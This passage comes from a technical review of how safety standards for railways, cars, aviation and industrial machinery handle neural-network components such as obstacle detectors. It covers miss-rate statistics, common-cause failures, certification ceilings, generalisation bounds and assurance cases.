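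Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of cards by buying them at random. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of images needed to see every class at least once is

∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx.

In the example, this gives an average of 52,617 images, but in simulations a batch of 90,000 was always enough. Peleska and colleagues use five such batches, or 450,000 images, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the miss rate varies between batches. For a measured miss rate of 2 per cent, the upper limit is about 2.1 per cent.

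Their simulations also suggest that an undiscovered class of misses would affect at most one image in 100,000, which they consider acceptable. That rate is acceptable for a single detector, which already misses far more than that. But if one obstacle in 100,000 were of a kind that all six detectors missed, the train would overlook 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles an hour, eight times the target.

All the figures in this example are invented, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time. Peleska and colleagues had tried the class-finding method only on handwritten digits. Like the simpler test, the method needs representative images.

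### Whether the detectors miss the same obstacles

Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 100 will both miss one in 10,000 if their errors are independent. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, they will both miss about one in 1,000, so the second detector reduces the number of missed obstacles by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

A common cause has a much greater effect with six detectors. The table uses the same assumptions as the freight train calculation, except that a share of each detector's misses is common to all six.

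| Share of misses common to all six | Missed obstacles per hour | Level met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 4 |
| 0.001% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | None |

To meet SIL 3, no more than about one miss in 33,000 may be common to all the detectors.

Detectors can miss the same obstacles even if they share no flaw, because some obstacles are harder to see. Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of easy obstacles and 31 per cent of hard ones, and one obstacle in ten is hard. The average miss rate is still 4 per cent. Even if the detectors fail independently within each type of obstacle, all six will miss a hard one with a probability of 0.31⁶, or about one in 1,100. The train then fails to detect 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ obstacles an hour, which meets only SIL 1.

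Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather the only common cause that designers can't avoid. They expect at least one camera in a pair to detect fog or snow from its degraded images, which would stop the train. This is plausible for fog thick enough to hide everything, but less convincing for light mist or dusk, when a person in dark clothes is hard to see even though the images still look normal.

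For other causes, they propose a statistical test of whether two detectors reach their answers in different ways. An algorithm marks the pixels essential to each detector's answer, which might show a car's wheels for one detector and its radiator grille for the other. A chi-square test then checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are related across many images. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

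A network that passes this test could still miss the same obstacles as its partner. One network may recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its grille, but darkness can hide both, so their failures aren't necessarily independent. Gleirscher and colleagues assume independent failures in their calculation. Peleska and colleagues planned to train an experimental railway detector but had not yet done so, so they had no measured misses to compare.

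Lohn's tests of five image networks provide some indirect evidence. The networks had different weaknesses, which suggests that a mixture of networks would help. But image damage such as blur generally made the networks less accurate, so their errors would tend to increase in the same conditions. Accuracy figures for each network can't show how often two networks got the same picture wrong.

The developers could measure this directly by running all six detectors on the same images and counting how often they all miss an obstacle. If they used 367,702 independent and representative images of obstacles, and at least one detector found the obstacle in every image, they could be 95 per cent confident that the hazard rate was below 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That would support SIL 2 without assuming that the detectors are independent of each other. SIL 3 would require about 2.5 million such images.

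This would be a better use of the images than measuring one detector's miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points. If the detectors were independent, a miss rate of 10 per cent would be low enough. By the formula above, about 120 images could show that a detector with a measured rate of 4 per cent was below that limit.

### ASIL decomposition

ASIL decomposition is the automotive rule that lets two ASIL A headlight circuits together satisfy an ASIL B requirement. Lohn gives two examples at higher levels, in which two ASIL B components together can achieve ASIL D, and an ASIL A and an ASIL B component together can achieve ASIL C. The levels add up, with A counting as 1 and D as 4. Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement alone, and the parts must be sufficiently independent.

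Automotive ASIL decomposition reduces the rigour required of each part, whereas the railway calculation multiplies failure probabilities. Decomposition suits conventional software, which has no measured failure probability to multiply. It is less useful for a network's misses, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set stricter requirements for them at higher ASILs. Two detectors whose chips and code meet ASIL B might still miss mostly the same pedestrians.

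*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the principle inside a single transformer, a network that can relate every part of its input to every other part. Each sensor, such as a camera or a lidar, would have its own encoder to convert its data into a common numerical form. The transformer would combine the encoded data, and decoders would produce outputs such as the positions of objects or driving commands. If the camera failed, the lidar's encoder would still supply information about the scene.

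This could help a car cope with a broken camera, but it is not yet a decomposition as ISO 26262 defines it. Both sensors feed the same transformer, so an error in the transformer can affect the result whichever sensor the data came from. Kirchner and colleagues liken the transformer's way of combining the data to a voter, but a voter needs separate answers to compare.

The proposed implementation reduces the separation further by projecting the lidar's measurements onto the camera image and feeding the combined data to a single vision network. A mistake in aligning the two sensors would therefore corrupt the combined data. Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without experiments and leave verifying independence to future work. A design closer to the rule would keep two complete detectors separate until a simple program compared their outputs, as the freight train does.

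### Accuracy and tolerable hazard rates

Engineers at the train maker Alstom are much less optimistic than Peleska and colleagues. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They note that accuracy targets for AI models are typically 80 to 99 per cent, and argue that this falls short of what the tolerable hazard rates for SILs require. They give obstacle detection as an example of a task where lives are at stake and no error is acceptable.

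Accuracy usually counts false alarms and misses alike, whereas a tolerable hazard rate counts only dangerous failures of a complete function, per hour. To convert an accuracy figure into a hazard rate, engineers need to know how often obstacles appear, which errors are dangerous and how the rest of the system responds to them. The table shows how much these factors matter for a detector with 99 per cent accuracy, assuming it also misses 1 per cent of obstacles.

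| What the engineers assume | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Every wrong answer is a failure, at ten images a second | 360 |
| One detector, with an obstacle every 12 hours | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Six such detectors, with a tenth of their misses in common | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Six such detectors, with independent misses | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right in practice about a single detector. If an obstacle appears every 12 hours, a detector that misses 1 to 20 per cent of obstacles has a failure rate about 80 to 1,700 times the SIL 1 limit. Their comparison doesn't rule out a system of several detectors, but its developers would have to show that the detectors rarely miss the same obstacle.

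They recommend more research on robustness, explanations and the limits of the operational design domain. One approach to robustness calculates a certificate for each image, which guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the network's answer. If that size is too small, the train could switch to a fallback, such as a human operator. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right, so a network that mistakes a fallen tree for a clear track could still have a strong certificate.

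Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that explanations calculated after training are only a representation of how a model reasons, and may be wrong. For now, they trust an explanation only if the model is simple enough for people to understand directly, such as a decision tree. This is a problem for the independence test that Gleirscher and colleagues propose, because it relies on calculated explanations to show that two detectors work differently.

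## Aviation: a ceiling on the level a learned component may hold

Peleska and colleagues would allow neural networks in a SIL 3 function based on a calculation. Aviation's rule-makers are more cautious. They keep the existing scale of development assurance levels (DALs), on which A is the strictest, but for now the main proposals exclude learned components from the top levels. At lower levels, developers who use them must do extra work on data and training.

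A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on a standard since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA, the European regulator, has published its own guidance and proposed a regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no general rules for learned components yet and decides each case separately.

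### The machine learning constituent

The committee presented its seventh draft to an FAA meeting in the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The draft leaves the existing standards in place, so aircraft makers still analyse the hazards, set the DAL and write ordinary software under DO-178C. It also adds a "machine learning constituent" between the system and its software. This constituent consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, and developers treat it as a single unit for assurance.

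In Pai's example of a camera that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports, the constituent would include the network and the program that shrinks each picture to the right size, but not the loudspeaker that sounds the warning. Grouping the network with the program makes sense because the program can meet its own specification and still make distant signs too small for the network to recognise.

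A constituent undergoes learning assurance, the counterpart of development assurance for conventional software. It is meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the result performs as required on new and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the steps in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V to form a W.

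| Stage | What the developers have to show | Illustration for the sign camera |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The constituent's requirements are correct and complete | It may miss a sign on at most two flights in 10,000 |
| Data | The data are complete, representative and correctly labelled | The pictures include signs at night, in rain and at every relevant distance |
| Training | Records show how each version of the model came about | An auditor can trace a version back to its pictures and settings |
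| Verification | The trained model meets its requirements on independent data | The miss rate holds at airports that supplied no training pictures |
| Implementation | The model on the aircraft performs like the trained one | Storing the weights with fewer digits has caused no new misses |
| Integration | The whole system works | The pilots hear the warning in time to stop |

The implementation stage matters because developers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to much less powerful computers on board the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that tests of a single piece of software can't show whether the network was transferred intact, so developers have to check this after integration.

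Which of these objectives apply and which documents developers must produce depend on how badly a failure would affect the aircraft. This improves on ISO/PAS 8800, whose requirements for a network's performance don't seem to get stricter as the ASIL rises.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a model in service is software, and is either correct or incorrect. Their slides also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are consistent only if a "correct" model is one that meets its threshold. If the sign camera is allowed to miss a sign on two flights in 10,000, one missed sign doesn't make it incorrect. This partly settles the dispute Pai described over whether software can have a failure rate, because the rate becomes one of the software's requirements.

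### Where the ceiling lies

Developers can't use the draft standard if the hazard analysis gives a level above DAL C. The committee says it set this ceiling because the technology is new. Air traffic systems have two separate scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), and 1 is the strictest level on both. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and excludes any model that keeps learning in service.

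EASA set a similar limit in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024 as guidance until formal rules exist. EASA says it did so because there is little operational experience with the guidance and no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It is even stricter about unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data.

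| Document | Strictest DAL allowed | Strictest SWAL allowed | Strictest AL allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ED-324, supervised learning | C | 2 | 3 |
| EASA's concept paper, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA's concept paper, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |

The first two rows agree for aircraft but not for air traffic control. A network at SWAL 2 could satisfy the draft standard and still be unacceptable under the concept paper. This matters because EASA wants the standard to serve both fields.

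The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, though some may have been about minor wording rather than substantive issues such as the ceiling. EUROCAE then opened a 45-day public consultation in August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

ED-324 was not published in June. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The worked examples and supporting information are due in June 2027, so even if the committee meets its new date, the first users will have to interpret the objectives without them for about six months.

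### EASA's other levels, and its proposed regulation

EASA also sorts AI into levels that describe how people and machines divide the work, and these are not safety levels. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decisions, while Level 1 systems help people gather information or decide. Level 2 systems decide or act by themselves under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

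These levels don't show how much harm a failure could do. A Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature has more authority than a Level 1 system that tells the crew which engine is on fire, but a mistake by the Level 1 system could be far worse. Developers therefore need to classify a system's safety impact as well as its level, and EASA treats safety impact as a separate criterion.

The proposed regulation, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and would turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be and bars learning during operation. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

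120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots, reports that the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and uses a scale of assurance levels from AL 2 to AL 6. If the blog is right, the proposal excludes only DAL A, the level assigned to catastrophic failures. The concept paper also excluded DAL B, so the ceiling may already be rising.

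The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would prefer tighter limits on AI's authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That is an objection to Level 2, whatever the DAL. The association also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision, which would rule out most deep networks at any level.

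Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as the approval of aircraft designs. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

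### No discount for being part of a larger system

Aircraft designers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level than the function it serves. For example, if two independent parts would both have to fail before the aircraft was lost, each may need only DAL B even though the function is DAL A. ASIL decomposition in cars is similar.

EASA doesn't allow such reductions for items inside a machine learning constituent. As Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule, a learned part must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system. The sign camera's network may be only one program among fifty, but if it misses a sign, the system gives no warning, even if the other 49 work correctly.

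Without this rule, designers could also easily avoid the ceiling by dividing a DAL B function between two networks and calling each of them DAL C. The reduction would depend on the networks failing independently, which developers find hard to demonstrate, as the freight train showed. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows. The restriction's wording refers to items within a constituent, so it's unclear whether a conventional monitor outside the constituent could lower the constituent's own level.

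### What a generalisation bound guarantees

LM-04, one of the hard objectives in the concept paper, calls for quantified generalisation bounds. A network usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. A generalisation bound is a guarantee, at a stated confidence, that the network's error rate on new inputs exceeds the measured rate by no more than a certain margin.

The simplest bound uses test data that played no part in training. If n is the number of independent test samples and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

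ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a million samples and 99 per cent confidence, n is 1,000,000 and δ is 0.01, so the margin is √(4.605/2,000,000), or about 0.0015. If the samples represent real use, a network with a measured error rate of 1 per cent therefore has a true rate of at most 1.15 per cent.

Guidance for large aircraft associates major failure conditions, the kind that lead to DAL C, with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The margin of 0.0015 can't be compared directly with this limit, because the margin is a probability per sample and the limit is a rate per hour for a whole system. The margin is 150 times too large only if the network makes one decision per flight hour and every error causes a major failure. If the aircraft needed the decision once in 1,000 hours, the figure for a network with no errors in the test would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, well within the limit.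 At ten decisions a second, it would be millions of times over the limit.

The choice of formula matters almost as much. Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the network made no errors or 10,000, so it is much wider than necessary when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation uses the number of errors.

| Errors in a million samples | Measured error rate | Upper limit from Hoeffding | Upper limit from the exact calculation |
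|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.15% | 1.02% |

If the test finds no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per sample, 330 times lower than Hoeffding's. For a component that makes one decision an hour, the same test would therefore meet the 10⁻⁵ limit using the exact bound but fail it using Hoeffding's. Developers would need 23 billion samples to reach a margin of 10⁻⁵ with Hoeffding's inequality.

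Neither formula helps if the samples aren't independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes a million in 28 hours. If those pictures come from 1,000 landings, and the network gets all the pictures from any one landing right or all of them wrong, the developers have only 1,000 independent samples. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 0.15 to 4.8 percentage points.

### Why the bounds fail for large networks

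Researchers have also developed bounds that start from the error rate on the training data, so that developers need not hold back a large test set. Because training selects one network from an enormous number of possible ones, these bounds add an allowance for the size of the choice. In the simplest version, with N possible networks, the margin becomes

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If each weight takes 8 bits, a network with w weights has at most 2⁸ʷ versions. With a million training samples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.7 percentage points for 100 weights, 5.3 for 1,000 and 17 for 10,000. Image networks often have many millions of weights, and for just one million the margin is 167 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

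More refined bounds do better, and EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), partly to find out how much better. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it with EU funding. They used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid a collision.

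In its final report of May 2024, the MLEAP consortium found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, giving some confidence that test performance would persist. For deep networks the results were inconclusive, and some measures based on the size of the weights gave better ratings to networks that generalised worse. LM-04 is therefore a reasonable requirement for small networks, but how to meet it for large ones remains unsolved with the methods the project tested.

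Even a tight bound depends on assumptions about the data. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and no tool it tried could isolate even some of them. Experts had to interpret all the methods carefully. The consortium therefore recommends supplementing the bounds with simulation, statistical tests and analysis of individual errors.

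It also asked what an accuracy of 95 per cent means when nobody knows how the errors are distributed. The damage finder had to detect dents and lightning strikes. If only one in 25 damaged areas came from lightning, a system could find every dent, miss every lightning strike and still be 96 per cent accurate.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA also wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small blocks and checking the data in each. If six conditions, such as visibility and the height of the sun, are each split into ten ranges, there are a million blocks. With twelve conditions, there are a trillion, and a million pictures would leave nearly all of them empty.

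Some developers hope to replace sampling with mathematical proof. The consortium found formal methods well suited to checking that an answer is stable, but mostly near one particular input. Proofs covering the entire input space are possible only in special cases where the network has few inputs.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA's best-known case is a small neural network that only recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, developed it to replace an algorithm that could calculate the recommendation but needed a lot of computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the case, and one of them, Cofer, works for Collins.

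The function is DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who decides whether to change altitude. Collins and the FAA chose an advisory function so that they could work out what new evidence a network requires without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, purpose and operating conditions. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared them, and which training tools and settings it had used. It reported test results against the requirements for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA usually uses for questions the rules don't cover. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

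The network received no relief for being only one part of the software, so the FAA and EASA agree on this point. The issue paper records how one applicant may show that one kind of network meets the requirements of DAL D. It doesn't lower those requirements or prove that networks in general can meet them.

The case was also easier than its low level suggests, because the network has a specification. The original algorithm presumably gives the right answer for any combination of inputs, so developers can use it to label as many examples as they like and check every output. The collision adviser in MLEAP also has a specification, because its task is to reproduce existing tables of recommended manoeuvres. The sign camera doesn't, since no program can determine with certainty which pixels show a sign. The agreement with Collins therefore doesn't solve the problem that makes most perception networks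 hard to certify, which is that they lack a specification.

### Deciding case by case or writing the rules first

The FAA set out its general approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap. It prefers existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and starts with narrow functions of low criticality. Its first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which changes in use. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

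The FAA also has the substantial objection that draft ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the resulting model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements. The questions on the right apply them to an altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | Question about the finished network |
|---|---|
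| Precision | How closely do its recommendations match the original algorithm's? |
| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its intended conditions, and outside them? |
| Expected error | How far off will it be on average in use? |
| Level of confidence | How sure can the developers be of that figure? |
| Sensitivity | Does a small change in the wind forecast change the recommendation sharply? |
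| Completeness of the data | Do the examples cover all valid combinations of inputs? |

The objection is sound. A process can show that developers were careful, but as Khlaaf argued about IEC 61508, the methods alone don't make a learned component's failures rare. Measurements of the finished network are more direct evidence, though they also depend on representative data, which only a careful process can provide. The draft standard requires verification of both the trained and the installed model, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

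Working case by case lets the FAA learn from real products before it writes general rules, but the next applicant may learn little from the last agreement. The maker of a landing camera can't learn how many runway pictures are enough from evidence that suits an altitude adviser with an exact reference. EASA's published objectives give every applicant the same starting point, but EASA wrote many of them, including LM-04, before anyone knew how to meet them.

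The two routes differ less in practice than they appear to, because EASA also handles early applications individually, using special conditions based on its concept papers. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may still have to prepare two sets of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep some useful systems off aircraft. They would like both authorities to recognise ED-324, as both already recognise DO-178C.

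### Whether the ceiling measures anything

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the ceiling in the draft standard as the outcome of a consensus, and say there is no agreement yet on guidance for DAL A or B. Neither the committee nor EASA derives its ceiling from the error rates of learned components, and the two set different ceilings for air traffic control. The same ceiling applies to an altitude adviser and a landing camera with the same DAL, although engineers can check the adviser against an exact reference and the camera only against labelled pictures.

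The ceiling reflects a lack of adequate methods, much like class III in TR 5469. Developers have to meet more demanding objectives at higher levels, and MLEAP's results show that some of these cannot currently be met for deep networks. A review of certification research cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

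Another gap would remain even with more testing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) objects that neither draft ED-324 nor EASA's proposal contains a criterion for whether an AI system's governing document is complete. The draft does ask developers to show that the constituent's requirements are complete, but for a camera they would again face the question of what counts as a sign.

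Two assessors will usually agree on whether a component is above the ceiling because they need only its DAL, whereas AI-SIL requires them to judge the complexity of a task. But the ceiling excludes networks that perform simple tasks as well as those that perform complex ones.

A reasonable first step would be to raise the ceiling for networks with few inputs and an exact reference, such as the collision adviser. Developers could compare the network with the original tables at every entry and try to prove that it behaves properly between entries. If they succeeded, the remaining doubt would be more about the tables and the rest of the system than about the learning. A conventional monitor could justify a further exception where it can recognise every dangerous output, though this would be as difficult for a camera as it is for missed hands.

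EASA's other condition, operational experience, will take longer to satisfy. The limit for hazardous failures, which lead to DAL B, is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. As with SIL 3, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million failure-free hours, or ten years for a thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Regulators don't ask this of conventional software, so asking it of networks would hold them to a higher standard. A fairer test would be whether networks at DAL C have clearly fewer dangerous errors in service than networks at DAL D doing comparable work. If they don't, adding more objectives would be a poor reason to allow networks at DAL B.

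## Industrial machinery: an argument or a conventional guard in place of an AI level

Aviation limits the safety level that a learned component can be assigned. For industrial machinery, some engineers would assign it no level. Its developers would either argue that it is safe enough for each particular use, or rely for safety on a conventional guard, which would be assigned the level instead.

### Why a table of measures doesn't carry over

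Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, took part in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, they conclude that lists of AI measures for each SIL would hardly work.

One reason is that a table can require code reviews at SIL 3 without anyone having to show how many faults the reviews find, so a committee looking for an equally effective measure for neural networks would have no figure to compare it with.

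The committee could use the failure targets for each SIL instead, but learned components mostly fall short of them. Adler and Kläs put the error rate of common classifiers at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures. If every error were dangerous and the function were rarely used, the worst of these classifiers would barely reach SIL 1, and the best would reach only the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

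An autonomous machine can also injure someone while doing exactly what its specification requires. Machine builders normally remove a hazard by design if they can, then add protective devices, and finally warn users about the remaining risk. A permanent limit on speed and force makes a robot that works beside people less dangerous, but also less productive. A protective function that slows the robot only when someone is near reduces output less, but it depends on more assumptions. A mobile robot that swerves around people has to predict where they will go. If its designers never considered cyclists in the yard, it could hit one, and following a list of measures would not necessarily reveal the omission.

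### Two claims about a detector

Adler and Kläs would replace the tables with an assurance case. Its developers would first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, much as Salay and Czarnecki propose for cars. They would also show that they had limited the consequences of the network's errors as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. The rest of the argument supports two claims:

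- The developers have made each dangerous kind of failure as unlikely as is reasonably practicable.
- The remaining probability of failure meets a set target.

Adler and Kläs explain in an article for KAN that the first claim takes account of costs and benefits, while the second needs quantitative evidence. The table shows why they want both. The assumed limit for a hand detector is one missed hand in 100, the SIL 2 maximum for a rarely used function.

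| Detector | Hands missed | Improvement still available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | A cheap lamp would halve the misses | Meets the target, but the developers could reasonably do more |
| B | 2% | None that is practicable | Misses the target and needs another safeguard |
| C | 0.5% | None that is practicable | Supports both claims |

For a machine, the obvious source of the target is the SIL. The SIL would then still set the numerical target, and the assurance case would replace only the table of methods. The SIL 2 test would also still require about 300 demands without a failure. A detector that misses one hand in 200 on average would pass such a test only about one time in five, so its developers would probably need a larger test that allows some misses.

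The assurance case adds a record of the assumptions. Suppose a supplier sells an infrared camera that reports whether a worker is in a danger zone. The supplier's claim that the reports are correct assumes that the worker's body heat is detectable through their clothing. The machine's manufacturer then has to restrict what people may wear near the machine, or choose another sensor.

Developers can also monitor the argument's claims and assumptions after the machine enters service. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting how often a detector misses a person in successive images. More than five misses in a row, say, would show that the argument no longer holds and needs review. The detector can't count its own misses, so the machine would need a second sensor, or software that finds the person in a later image and works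 back through the earlier ones to identify the misses.

### Whether assessors would agree

Adler and Kläs discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, Germany's statutory accident insurers, and workplace safety and standards bodies. One concern was that two assessors might reach different verdicts on the same assurance case. An existing framework for safety cases describes how to assess them, but not when to accept the result. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but a review of these found no plausible justification for relying on any of them when deciding whether to put a critical system into use.

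Trade secrets were another concern. The full argument runs from the component supplier through the machine's manufacturer to the factory that uses the machine, and if the supplier hides its part, the others can't check that part for mistakes. Very few people also know both safety engineering and data science well. Adler and Kläs consider assurance cases cost-efficient because developers work only on what contributes to safety, but they concede that a checklist takes less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper.

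These concerns make it hard to compare products. Two hand detectors could both have an accepted assurance case even if one missed four times as many hands as the other. If the suppliers had measured failure probabilities for the same kind of use, a buyer could compare those, but would have to rely on the assessors' judgement for the rest of each argument.

In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) support assurance cases but acknowledge that the evidence for their value is weak. The team comes from two German federal authorities and Fraunhofer and includes Adler, so it isn't an independent judge of his proposal. They found no detailed assurance case for AI in machinery, three years after ExamAI had recommended developing them. They also point out that AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, breaks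 "sufficiently safe" down into claims such as "sufficiently good data" and "a sufficiently correct model", which assessors can't judge separately because each depends on the other.

To remedy this, Wolny and colleagues plan to develop a reference example in public. Anyone could object to its arguments, and the community would compare different ways of structuring the same evidence. Locherer and colleagues want developers to make precise, measurable claims that an assessor can check one at a time. Both ideas could make verdicts more consistent. A trial with independent assessors, as suggested for AI-SIL, would show whether they do.

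### What EU law will require

Whether assessors agree will soon have legal consequences. The Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and explicitly counts software as a possible safety component. Its first annex lists, in two parts, products that present a serious potential risk. Products in Part A must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of products in Part B may declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose.

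Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but the Regulation doesn't define the phrase. Wolny and colleagues apply it only to systems that keep learning in use. If a network detects people but doesn't keep learning in use, they would place it under Part B, which lists devices for detecting people. Locherer and colleagues apply Part A to machine-learning safety components in general.

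For now, the manufacturer of such a detector needs a notified body under either reading. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that there were no harmonised standards for AI under the Regulation. The disagreement will matter once such a standard exists, because only the narrower reading would let the manufacturer do without outside assessment.

To decide what belongs in the annex, the Commission considers how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid it. Engineers use similar factors to set a SIL or an ASIL, but here the result determines only who checks the product. The annex sets no failure rate, so two components in Part A may need very different reliability.

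The EU AI Act doesn't give a figure either. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A detector that finds 95 per cent of hands might be appropriate behind a locked fence, but not as the only protection against a saw. The manufacturer has to justify the level it chooses, and an assurance case is one way to do that.

The AI Act's requirements were originally due to apply directly to AI in machinery, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July 2026. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. That leaves about a year and a half in which the Machinery Regulation applies without them, though its general safety requirements still hold. Manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements.

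Manufacturers also have little official guidance. The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation won't be binding, and most of it is unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors haven't agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. Locherer and colleagues found no systematic method that notified bodies accept for assessing AI safety components, though such methods exist for conventional software.

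Under the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), notified bodies will assess only the self-evolving system built into a machine, not the whole machine. For example, if the system works only when people wear certain clothes, the notified body can check that the supplier has stated this, but the machine's manufacturer has to act on it.

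### A robot with a speed and distance limiter

With a conventional guard, the manufacturer may not need to show how often the network is wrong. Suppose a network plans the movements of a robot arm that packs boxes near people. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, whether a person or a trolley. A short conventional program, the limiter, then caps the speed so the arm can always stop before reaching the object.

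If the arm moves towards a person at speed v, the person walks towards it at speed w, the limiter takes time t to react and the brakes slow the arm at rate a, the distance needed is

d = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a).

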